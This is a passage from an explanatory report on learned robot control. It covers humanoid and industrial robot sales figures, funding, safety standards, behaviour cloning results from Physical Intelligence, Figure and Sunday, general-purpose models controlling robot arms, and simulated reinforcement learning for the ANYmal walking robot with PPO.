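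There was less research on two-legged robots, and its results were more modest, although some robots could climb stairs, run and walk outdoors. Companies had shown more advanced skills but hadn't published enough detail to establish whether they had used RL. Expensive hardware also limited testing. That obstacle has since shrunk. The Chinese companies Agibot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000 humanoids in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026). Any company that sells two-legged robots with an RL-trained walking controller is now at level 5, but shipment figures don't show which companies do.

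Most commercial wheeled robots still navigated by conventional methods, which build a map, locate the robot on it and plan a path. Early RL systems often either were not compared with these methods or failed to beat them. In later tests, RL did better among dense obstacles and in narrow passages, but mainly in limited real-world settings. Tang and colleagues blame the slow adoption on RL's weaknesses in safety, interpretability and coping with new conditions. In one of the larger field tests, an RL policy controlled the cruising speed of 100 cars to smooth traffic, within limits engineers had set by hand.

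Results with robot arms depended on how much the task varied. RL did best at grasping, assembly and turning objects in the hand, where developers can list the objects and define the reward beforehand. Warehouse companies had reportedly adopted similar grasping systems. A study by the roboticist Jianlan Luo and others found RL assembly policies more robust to disturbances than solutions from professional integrators, the firms that build robot cells. RL assembly had still not spread widely in industry. Picking and placing arbitrary objects in unfamiliar surroundings remained an open problem, as did long household tasks.

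Robot arms with learned controllers have moved further into factories since then, although it is often unclear how much RL contributed. Humanoid's results with bearing rings and cluttered totes are better evidence for RL than most of what was available in 2024, but they come from one company. *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Rise Nearly 300% in the First Half of 2026* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese-language report on figures from Counterpoint Research, describes Agibot's G2 robots working on electronics and car-parts production lines. It also reports that another Chinese company, Galbot, completed acceptance checks on a production line at the battery maker CATL. Such work would rank at level 3 or 4 if RL had trained the robots, but Yang doesn't describe the training. Galbot has developed a VLA for industrial work, and developers can train a VLA entirely by imitation.

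A later review, *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe, 2025), describes the same six levels and lists assembly, inspection and process control as industrial uses of RL. The list shows what researchers have tried but does not count the plants that use RL.

### Five million industrial robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, compiles sales figures from robot suppliers and national associations. The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. Factories now use 5 million robots, over twice as many as seven years earlier. In 2025 the IFR had forecast 575,000 installations for the year, so conventional automation is growing faster than it expected. It forecasts 806,000 installations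 for 2029.

China accounted for 59% of the new robots. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that, of the 354,000 robots installed there, 96,400 went to the electrical and electronics industry and 78,900 to the car industry, together about half. Both industries often make long runs of the same product, which suits an arm that repeats programmed motions.

These statistics count machines, so a welding robot that replays a fixed path and a picking robot with a neural network each add one to the total. If a supplier later installs an RL policy on an existing arm, the total doesn't change. The figures therefore can't be used to work out RL's share of the market, but they show that learning robots compete with a familiar technology whose sales are still rising.

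### Humanoids and what their buyers do with them

Humanoid sales are a better guide to the use of learned control, because many humanoid developers rely on it. The IFR counted humanoids for the first time in its 2026 statistics. Around 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional service use, according to *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (Reuters, 2026). Under the IFR's definition, a humanoid must look human-like and operate autonomously in places designed for people, but it doesn't need legs.

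Other counts are much higher than the IFR's 7,000. Omdia put the 2025 total at over 13,000, and IDC (2026), another market research firm, put it at over 18,000. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) reports an estimate by the firm Interact Analysis that manufacturers produced over 20,000. Definitions probably explain much of the difference. The IFR left out consumer and military robots, and its announcement, in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), describes the 7,000 as full-size machines over 140 centimetres tall. Yang reports strong demand for small models such as Unitree's G1, which that height limit would exclude. Production figures also include unsold robots.

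Sales of humanoid robots are clearly growing fast, but estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 still differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three counts: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, over 22,000 from Counterpoint and over 30,000 from a Chinese alliance that counted only Chinese vendors. IDC later put the global figure at nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body gave a figure of over 40,000 for China alone.

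Counterpoint's breakdown by use, which Yang gives, is more informative than the totals. The numbers of robots below are rough conversions from the percentages.

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research, education and data collection | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Guiding visitors and retail | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
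| Logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

At the IFR's forecast rate for 2026, factories would install about 330,000 industrial robots in six months, more than 100 for every humanoid that went into manufacturing. IDC's breakdown for 2025 is similar, with over 85% of humanoids used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Interact Analysis estimated that only about 10% of the humanoids produced that year went into real-world applications. That would be around 2,000 robots, up from dozens in 2024.

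TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* quotes a Smart Analytics Global estimate that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026. This seems to conflict with Counterpoint's figures, in which guiding, retail, manufacturing and logistics together come to only 37%. The two firms probably classify entertainment differently, since commercial use includes robots that companies rent out to dance at events as well as shop guides.

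Even a robot in a factory may not be doing useful work. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions and to companies that wanted data for training AI models. Carmakers were testing humanoids only in small numbers, sometimes ten or more per company but often fewer. The IFR's announcement describes the 7,000 as intended for applications beyond research and entertainment, which seems to conflict with Bieller's account unless it refers to what the robots were designed for rather than how buyers used them. The announcement also says most current uses are specialised and often need teleoperation, in which a human operator supplies some of the skill that a policy is supposed to learn.

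### Funding ahead of revenue

Investors are paying for what robots might do later. In October 2026 the American start-up Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for other companies' robots, was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, up from $11.5 billion in a funding round earlier that year. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the company had no revenue yet (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Two weeks before the talks were reported, it had opened a test version of its latest models to outside developers. At the launch, it acknowledged that automating warehouses, construction or surgery would each take an entire company.

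Its rival Skild AI has customers. Dina reports that investors valued Skild at $14 billion in January 2026 and that the company said in September its annual run-rate revenue had passed $100 million. A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so that means a little over $8 million a month. The January valuation was about 140 times the September run rate, which makes sense only if investors expect sales to multiply. The revenue figure doesn't show how many robots perform a task unaided, because customers may be paying for development work or trials.

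Unitree shows that a robot maker can succeed before its robots are much use in factories. Yang describes the company as consistently profitable and strongest in the research and education market. He also reports that it has listed its shares in Shanghai. Its success is good evidence of demand for robots to experiment with, but much weaker evidence of demand for robots as workers.

Forecasts vary as widely as the counts. IDC expects humanoid shipments to exceed 510,000 in 2030, while Bank of America, quoted by Reuters, estimates 1.2 million. Either figure would be far more than in 2025, but neither forecast is specific to RL.

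### RL that no count records

The spread of RL and the spread of useful robots are separate questions, and market figures can mislead about both. Developers often train walking controllers with RL, so a humanoid dancing at a trade fair may depend on RL more than any welding arm in a car plant. Because a large share of humanoids are used for entertainment, much of the RL in commercial robots may be used for tasks with little direct industrial value.

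Buyers may also not know that a robot uses RL. A sales record for Spot, for example, would list an inspection robot but not its RL-trained walking policy. Suppliers have little reason to name the training method and may treat it as a trade secret. A survey of factory managers about RL use would probably miss such cases. Surveying robot developers would find more of them, but might also include projects that never reached a customer.

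The definition of RL adds to the uncertainty. Tang and colleagues include grasping systems that choose one grip from a list of candidates, carry it out without further adjustment and learn from whether it lifted the object. Many researchers treat this as a classification problem. Limiting RL to policies that plan over a sequence of actions would exclude some of the most successful warehouse systems, but a loose definition would include almost any robot that records its failures.

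### Why plants keep buying programmed robots

The IFR expects industrial robots to remain central to manufacturing because production tasks are repetitive and need millimetre precision at high speed. In its May 2026 statement, which appears in windpress.info's *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of National Strategy*, the IFR predicts wide adoption of AI in conventional industrial robots over the next five to ten years. It doesn't expect mass adoption of humanoids as general factory helpers in the near or medium term.

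A learned policy can be too slow to use even if it never fails. If a programmed arm moves a part every six seconds and a learned policy takes eight, the programmed arm moves 600 parts an hour and the learned one 450. The programmed arm would have to be stopped for 15 minutes of every hour to move as few. A learned policy has a better chance where parts vary so much that the programmed arm keeps stopping.

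Plants can often remove that variation more easily than they can train a robot to handle it. A tray that holds every part in the same position may replace a sophisticated policy. Engineering such a cell is expensive, but a long production run spreads the cost. If the engineering costs $60,000, it adds 6 cents to each part in a run of a million, but $3 in a run of 20,000. Learning therefore looks most promising for short runs and frequent changes, provided that each new product doesn't need its own simulator, reward and weeks of specialist tuning. The IFR lists training and maintenance costs among the main obstacles for humanoids, along with a weak business case, especially in factories.

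Even programmed robots are far from universal. According to IFR's *Press Releases*, factories worldwide have 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, compared with 1,066 in South Korea. Many plants that don't use RL don't use robots at all, so RL's slow adoption partly reflects the limited use of robots in general.

Safety rules favour equipment whose failures engineers can predict. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot and another for the complete cell, so a safe arm isn't enough if the gripper or the layout is dangerous. Safety functions such as an emergency stop commonly have to meet "performance level d" under another standard, ISO 13849, which means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers normally show this by analysing the components and circuits. To show it for a neural network by testing alone, they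 would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or roughly 340 years on one robot.

Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the safety functions separate from the policy. A scanner that stops the arm when a person comes close works the same way whether the arm is programmed or trained with RL. This is harder with a two-legged robot, because cutting the power may make it fall on someone. The Robot Report, summarising the IFR's trends for 2026, says AI-driven autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight much more complex, and that humanoids need certification to ISO safety standards.

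Programmed robots are also easier to repair. When one stops, a technician can see which step it had reached, check the sensor for that step and correct a single position. A neural network has no separate steps to edit. New training data may fix the fault, but may also change how the robot handles parts it used to handle well, so the plant has to test it again. Retesting to a 99.9% target would occupy the bin-picking arm for about a day after every update.

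Updates also complicate liability. If an arm damages a machine, the cause may lie with the robot maker, the integrator, the developer of the policy or the plant that supplied the training data. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so an injured worker could claim against the developer of a defective policy. The rules don't cover a factory's lost production, so buyers and suppliers have to settle that risk by contract.

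The IFR reports that robots-as-a-service, in which customers pay to use a robot instead of buying it, is already the dominant business model for transport and logistics robots in the United States. If payment depends on completed work, the supplier bears more of the cost of slow cycles and failed updates.

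## Behaviour cloning in laboratories and field trials

Most robots that have learned to handle objects started by copying people, mainly because this is faster than learning by trial and error. Google's QT-Opt arms made 580,000 attempts to learn grasping, whereas a person with a remote control can record a complete example of a new task in minutes. In September 2026 a humanoid that had learned from recordings of people completed 56% of its chores in homes that were new to it, compared with 8% for the same design without the largest set of recordings. Even 56% is too low for paid work, and developers disagree about whether more recordings alone will raise it.

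### Recording the demonstrations

In teleoperation, the operator moves a set of handles or a small copy of the robot's arms, and the robot follows. The recordings match what the policy will see and do, but each hour of data takes an hour of both the robot's time and a skilled person's time.

Some companies therefore record people without a robot. The American start-up Sunday gives volunteers a sensor glove to wear while they do housework. According to ITHome's *US Start-up Releases Robot AI Model ACT-2* (2026), the glove costs about $200 to make and closely matches the hand of Sunday's robot, Memo, so the recorded movements transfer easily. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, is building a dataset called Index from recordings of everyday human activity. GeekPark's *Figure AI Claims to Have Found a Scaling Law for Robots* (2026) reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of activity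 every second, as if 2,100 people were recording at once. But a person's body differs from a robot's, and Figure still collects separate data for each task.

Developers also choose which recordings to use. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* explains that the company excluded slow or failed demonstrations when training a parcel-handling robot, but kept those in which the operator corrected a mistake. These corrections show the policy how to recover, which is also the purpose of DAgger.

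### Moving in chunks

Early cloned policies chose one command at a time, but most newer ones predict short runs of commands, called action chunks. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a Physical Intelligence model that predicts 50 commands at once, which is one second of movement for most of its robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then switches to a new chunk based on fresh camera images.

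Besides limiting the growth of small errors, chunks help with pauses. If an operator hesitates before closing the gripper, a policy that chooses one command at a time may learn to keep a motionless gripper still. A one-second chunk usually includes the end of the pause.

Executing actions in chunks slows the robot's reactions. If a part slips just after a chunk begins, the arm may continue for up to half a second before it responds. The model also needs time to compute the next chunk while the arm is still moving. Ai and colleagues therefore simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training, so that each new chunk continues smoothly from the current movement.

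### Why the average of two good grasps fails

People do the same task in different ways, and a simple policy may copy the average. Suppose a robot has to pick up a bearing ring. Half the demonstrators grip it by the left rim, 4 cm left of the centre, and half by the right rim, 4 cm right of the centre. If the policy outputs a single position p and training minimises the squared distance from the demonstrations, the average loss is

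½(p + 4)² + ½(p − 4)² = p² + 16

The loss is smallest at p = 0, so the trained policy closes the gripper on the hole in the middle. Always choosing the right-hand rim would work every time, but its loss is 32, twice the loss at p = 0.

One solution is to round positions to a fixed list, so that the policy can give each rim a probability of 50% and pick one. Flow matching avoids the rounding error by turning random numbers into an action in several steps. In training, a computer takes a recorded action a and a random number ε, and mixes them:

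x = (1 − τ)ε + τa

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded action). The network receives x, τ and the camera images, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. To generate an action, the policy starts from a new random number and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction.

π0.7 takes five such steps. If the random numbers have a standard deviation of 1 cm, a perfectly trained network that starts at 0.5 cm would move through these positions:

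0.5 → 0.4 → 0.8 → 1.8 → 2.9 → 4.0

The point ends on the right rim, but if it had started at −0.5 cm, it would have ended on the left one. At the first step the network aims for the average of the two, because nothing in pure noise indicates which rim to choose. Once the point has moved a little to the right, it is much more likely to belong to a right-hand grasp, so the next steps lead there. Diffusion policies remove noise in a similar way. A real policy does this for a whole chunk of commands at once. For two six-jointed arms with grippers, a chunk of 50 commands contains 700 numbers.

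### From RT-1 to π0.7

Google's RT-1 (2022) learned many tasks from recorded demonstrations and chose its movements from lists of fixed values. RT-2 (2023) started from a model already trained on images and text from the web, so it could apply some of that knowledge to objects missing from the robot data. ACT and Diffusion Policy, also from 2023, improved the movements. ACT combined action chunks with a low-cost teleoperation system for two arms, and Diffusion Policy produced actions by removing noise. Tony Zhao, who led ACT, and Cheng Chi, who led Diffusion Policy, later founded Sunday.

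Physical Intelligence brought these ideas together in π0 (2024), which learned from several kinds of robot and used flow matching. The company called it a prototype and hoped such a model would need only a modest amount of new data for each new task.

π0.7, from April 2026, has about 5 billion parameters. Its main addition is a set of labels for each recording, which give its speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. The model can then learn from poor attempts without treating them as good ones. When the robot works, its developers ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that only about the fastest 15% of recordings reached.

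Ai and colleagues tested whether the labels helped models learn to fold shirts and shorts. They ranked the human recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. The model trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality fell, whereas adding the weaker recordings could make the model trained without labels worse.

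Training π0.7 without the 20% of robot data with the most diverse tasks hurt its performance on new tasks much more than leaving out a random 20%. The model often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues warn that it is hard to be sure a task is new, because such a large dataset may contain similar movements under another label.

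In one of the more convincing tests, the model folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its folding data came from smaller robots. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%. These were the operators' first attempts, so the result doesn't show that the model would match an operator who had practised.

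People can also coach π0.7 through a long task by voice. It fails when simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but succeeds with step-by-step instructions such as "open the air fryer". Physical Intelligence used the recorded instructions to train a second policy that gives such instructions automatically, and the robot did about as well as it had with a live coach. This added a new task without new recordings of arm movements.

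### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure's first Helix model split control between a large, slow network that interpreted the scene and a small one that, according to Figure's *Helix*, sent commands 200 times a second. Helix 02 could do long tasks such as washing dishes, but only after Figure had collected data in the place where the robot would work. Figure tried to remove that requirement with Helix 2.5.

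Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and ran 140 trials of each of three chores. Park (2026) reports in *Helix 2.5, a Humanoid Model That Did Housework in 30 Unfamiliar Homes* that staff scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the beds before each trial. The robot had to finish the whole job within a time limit, such as three minutes for each towel, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Figure compared two versions of the model with the same design and task data, one that had first learned from Index and one that started from random settings.

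| Chore | What counted as success | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

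Figure gives the lower total as 9%, but the counts come to 8.3%. Either way, the gap is far too large to be chance, and since only the Index training differed, the recordings of people almost certainly caused it. The evaluation was blind, according to ifanr's *Figure Sends a Robot Empty-Handed into Strangers' Homes* (2026), which reduces the risk of biased scoring.

Figure calls the result "zero-shot", but only the homes and the objects were new. The company had trained a separate policy for each chore, using data from other places. GeekPark's reporter also thought the homes looked rather like 30 well-lit show flats.

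The success rate for the whole job understates how well the robot handled each item. If success on each item was independent of the others, a 62% chance of folding all four towels would mean about 89% for each towel, and 40% for the toys would mean about 94% for each toy. The robot was therefore fairly good at handling single items but had to handle too many in a row without a mistake.

### Laundry, car parts and a four-day project

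Sunday reports much higher reliability on a narrower task. In tests of its ACT-2 model, its Memo robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. GeekPark points out that this can't be compared directly with Figure's 62%, because each of Sunday's trials involved only one garment. At 99.1% per garment, Memo would fold four in a row successfully 96% of the time, so it still looks well ahead on folding. But Figure's robot also had to balance on two legs, whereas Memo has wheels.

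Sunday then placed Memo in 20 homes for several weeks in autumn 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Nearly 2,000 Garments Folded*, reports that Memo did 121 folding jobs with 1,860 garments, and that 99.8% of the working time needed no teleoperation. Human takeovers lasted less than three minutes on average. These are good figures for homes where the robot had no extra training, but the share of time without teleoperation is not a success rate, because a robot can fold a shirt badly and move on without help. The households had also volunteered through a waiting list, so they may have been more patient than ordinary customers.

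An industrial laundry demands more of a robot. Nikitas (2026), in *French Robot Folds Towels for 18 Hours Without Human Help*, reports a 99.5% success rate for a robot from Gobano Robotics. That would mean one failure in 200 towels, a useful standard for folding robots however their makers train them.

According to Sacra's investor profile *figure ai*, Figure's earlier robot loaded over 90,000 parts at a BMW plant in 11 months. It ran for about 1,250 hours, so it loaded roughly 72 parts an hour. That running time equals about 125 ten-hour shifts, far fewer than the working days in 11 months. The total is good evidence of endurance, but it doesn't show how often workers had to help.

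Smaller companies can now try behaviour cloning without building their own model. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets them upload demonstrations, adapt one of its models and run it over the internet. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a cycle in which a developer collects demonstrations, trains the model, tests the robot and uses its failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, the company Almond had a robot smoothing the edges of spacers, small parts used in the robot itself. Another customer's wheel loader filled a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah with nobody on board. Physical Intelligence published these as examples, without success rates. It also acknowledged that some users had network problems, which matter because a robot may be holding something when it loses its connection.

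### General-purpose models at the controls

A different approach appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with no special training for robots, and people soon connected it to robot arms. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap arm, which it did very well after five attempts. The model takes in camera images, reasons about the next move and outputs a position for the gripper, which conventional software converts into joint angles.

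The model can also imitate without any training. Jiqizhixin's *Is the OpenAI of Robotics OpenAI Itself?* (2026) reports that a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University gave it a video of a person doing a new task, and the arm repeated the task on the first attempt. But the model did worse when small errors mattered. In one set of tests, it put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its tight slot in only 2 of 20.

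Speed and cost are the bigger obstacles in a factory. Shuzhi Qianxian's *The Astra Shockwave and 50 Days in Embodied AI* (2026) reports a delay of 18.56 seconds per decision. BMW's line allows 37 seconds to load parts, enough for about two decisions. In one test, putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026) reports a cheaper set-up at about $5 per attempt. Astra picked out the right object 90% of the time, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. But at $5 a cycle, running 3,000 cycles a day would cost $15,000 a day.

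*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, measured newer language models on a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

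Results varied widely around this average from task to task. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor in all ten scenes, so its true success rate on that task is probably at least 74%. Together, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none left any laundry in the washing machine. These models did worst with cloth, which cloned policies handle best, although folding laundry and loading it are different tasks.

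RoboColiseum, another simulated test, shows a similar division. Xinzhiyuan's *Upset at RoboColiseum* reports that general-purpose models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but that all four general-purpose models did worse than a specialised policy called Paimon at manipulation tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

A robot can use a general-purpose model without waiting for it at every step. The model can write a program in advance, for example. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes tests on a real two-armed robot, with eight tasks and 30 trials of each. The model took no part once the trials began, so its slowness didn't affect them. At that 92% success rate, the robot would still fail about 240 times in 3,000 cycles. Alternatively, a VLA can propose several movements and Astra can choose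 among them. Shuzhi Qianxian reports that this raised one VLA's success rate from 5.8% to 25.8% without new data or training.

These limits may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis of robot benchmarks, ranks general-purpose models first and second among all robot policies. On five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the leading policy now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Playground also found that the models were still slow and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

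If this progress continues, developers may need fewer demonstrations to teach a robot what to do. They will probably still need a small, fast policy to control its movements, and demonstrations are a good way to train one.

### Three alleged ceilings

Critics of cloning argue that a cloned policy can't be faster than its demonstrators. Humanoid's bearing-ring robot is evidence for this, since it passed its demonstrators' speed only after RL. Helix 2.5 was also slow, taking over five minutes to fold four towels in Figure's video, according to Zhidongxi's *Figure's New Model Is Here* (2026). Developers can drop slow recordings, as Figure did with parcels, or ask for a fast performance, as Physical Intelligence does. Both bring the robot closer to the best demonstrations, but neither trains it to find a quicker method that nobody has recorded.

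Rare failures are harder to deal with. Suppose a bearing ring jams in the gripper once in 1,000 cycles. To record 50 jams by chance, operators would need about 50,000 demonstrations, or over 400 hours of work at 30 seconds each. They could stage 50 jams in an afternoon, but only if somebody had thought of that failure. They can find unexpected failures by running the robot and recording what goes wrong, but each improvement makes the robot fail less often, so the next failure takes longer to find.

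The third objection is the cost of data. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success* that Figure decided to spend $1 billion in a year paying people to film their chores. At its reported growth rate, Index would gain about 18 million hours in a year, at roughly $54 an hour. Only a company that expects to sell a great many robots can justify that spending. An ordinary factory would have to adapt another company's model, and Physical Intelligence is trying to create a market for such models.

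Figure replies that more data will keep improving the results. It trained models on four amounts of Index data, each twice the last, and the error in predicting the next action fell with each doubling. It forecast the fourth result almost exactly from the first three. This is useful for planning, but the forecast was of prediction error, and cloned policies for Pong and driving have predicted people's actions better while performing worse. Figure has published only two success rates for real homes, 8% without Index and 56% with it. Two rates are too few to tell whether doubling the data again would raise success to 60% or 80%.

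Two competitors criticised the results. Zhao of Sunday said that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and pointed to the 183 failures. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, took the same figures as proof that imitation can't generalise. By his definition, a robot generalises only if it works in a new place every time. That goes too far, because the robot made 94 beds in homes where it had never trained. Zhao's criticism is harder to answer, because even if the error rate per towel halved, from 11% to 5.5%, the robot would still fail to finish a set of four about one time in five.

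### Rival or first stage?

The best evidence that cloning can rival RL comes from π0.7, a single general model that matched the separate policies Physical Intelligence had improved by RL (π\*0.6) at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. Its throughput was higher on boxes and the hardest laundry. But its training data included attempts by those same RL policies. When Ai and colleagues removed all recordings of robots working by themselves, performance fell on every task, especially in throughput. This also removed attempts by policies trained without RL, so the test doesn't show exactly how much RL contributed.

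π0.7 is thus a copy of people and of robots that had already improved by trial and error. RL's contribution is indirect, as it is for walking robots that learn from an RL-trained teacher. Imitation can be the last stage of training as well as the first, because it combines the skills of several specialists in one model.

Other leading systems also combine imitation with RL. According to ITHome, Memo's model learned first from glove recordings and then by practising on Sunday's robots. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* says the model's body controller learned from over 1,000 hours of human movement and from RL in simulation, and that it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

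If a robot does many different jobs and a person can easily fix its mistakes, a buyer will usually find it simpler to record more demonstrations than to design a reward and a safe way for the robot to practise. The case for RL is stronger when a robot repeats one task thousands of times a day, because failures are costly, successes are easy to check, and even the best operator may be too slow to copy.

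## Walking and flying robots trained in simulation

A walking robot takes thousands of steps a day, and one bad step can make it fall. Teleoperation is a poor way to demonstrate walking because no operator can set twelve leg joints fifty times a second, so researchers tried RL in simulation. By 2019, a policy trained this way walked faster and more accurately on a real four-legged robot than the best conventional controller for that robot. Walking has since become the clearest example of RL in products that customers buy.

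### Thirty-four days of practice in twenty minutes

Much of the research comes from the Swiss university ETH Zurich and uses ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog, made by ANYbotics. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 4,096 ANYmals at once on a single graphics processor. All the copies shared one policy. Fifty times a second, it received each robot's speed and tilt, the positions and speeds of its joints, its previous action and 108 measurements of the ground height around it. The policy then set a target position for each joint, and a simple conventional controller turned the targets into motor torques.

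After every 24 time steps, or about half a second of simulated time, the computer pooled the experience of all the robots and updated the policy. It did this 1,500 times in under 20 minutes. Each copy practised for only 12 minutes, but together they accumulated about 34 days of walking. Learning to walk on flat ground took less than four minutes. Earlier policies for rough ground had needed between 12 and 120 hours.

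Short training runs help because developers rarely get the reward right the first time. Some early policies dragged a leg or held the body unreasonably high or low, so Rudin and colleagues adjusted the reward and trained again. Adding more robots did not always help. If the total data per update stayed the same, each robot contributed a shorter stretch of walking, and when the stretches fell below about half a second, it was harder for the algorithm to connect actions with their consequences.

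### The reward, term by term

The reward at each step was a weighted sum of nine terms.

| Term | Weight | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−(error in forward and sideways speed)² / 0.25) | 1 | Moving at the commanded speed |
| exp(−(error in turning speed)² / 0.25) | 0.5 | Turning at the commanded rate |
| −(vertical speed)² | 4 | Not bouncing |
| −(rolling and pitching speed)² | 0.05 | Keeping the body level |
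| −(joint accelerations² + joint speeds²) | 0.001 | Smooth leg movements |
| −(joint torques)² | 0.00002 | Low effort |
| −(rate of change of joint targets)² | 0.25 | Steady commands |
| −(number of collisions) | 0.001 | Keeping knees and shins off obstacles |
| Sum over the feet of (time in the air − 0.5 seconds) | 2 | Longer steps |

A robot that misses its commanded speed by 0.2 metres per second still earns 85% of the first term, and one that misses by 0.5 earns 37%. If the command is to walk at 1 metre per second, a robot that stands still earns about 2% of the term, and one that shuffles forward at a tenth of that speed earns about 4%. The reward therefore distinguishes slightly better attempts from slightly worse ones long before any robot can walk.

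No term in the reward specified a gait, yet the policies always learned to trot. An attempt ended if the robot's body touched the ground, which discouraged falling because the robot could earn no more reward.

### How PPO limits each update

Rudin and colleagues trained the policy with PPO. Each batch of data shows what happened when the old policy acted, so it is a poor guide to a new policy that behaves very differently. PPO deals with this by removing the benefit of large changes. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the objective that PPO maximises, which in slightly different symbols is

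J(θ) = E[min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)]

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and ρ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The advantage, Â, estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result in that situation. A second network, the critic, estimates that usual result. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε set to 0.2 for ANYmal.

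Suppose the old policy chose an action 10% of the time and it turned out well, with an advantage of 1. Raising its probability to 12% makes both ρ and the objective 1.2. Raising it to 30% leaves the objective at 1.2, so going beyond 12% gains nothing more from this action until new data arrive. If the action turned out badly, cutting its probability below 8% likewise gains nothing more.

PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values so that training can correct changes in the wrong direction. Suppose the advantage is −1 but an update has raised the action's probability from 10% to 15%. The clipped value is −1.2 and the unclipped value is −1.5. PPO uses −1.5, so training still pushes the probability back down at full strength. Because PPO always uses the lower value, the original paper, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), calls the result a pessimistic bound. The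 first ANYmal policies used TRPO, an older related method that needs more computation to limit each update.

### Harder ground, changing friction and sudden pushes

Few untrained robots would climb a full-sized stair, so Rudin and colleagues arranged the ground in levels of increasing difficulty, as in a video game. Stair height rose from 5 cm to 20 cm, and slopes from flat to 25 degrees. A robot moved up a level if it walked off the edge of its 8-metre square, and down a level if it covered less than half the commanded distance. Robots that finished the top level were sent back to a random one, so that the policy kept training on easier ground.

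The researchers also used domain randomisation: they varied the ground friction from robot to robot, added errors to the sensor readings and shoved each robot every ten seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 metre per second. An earlier ETH team trained with 30 versions of ANYmal whose parts varied in mass by up to 15%, because cables and electronics made the robot's design files inaccurate.

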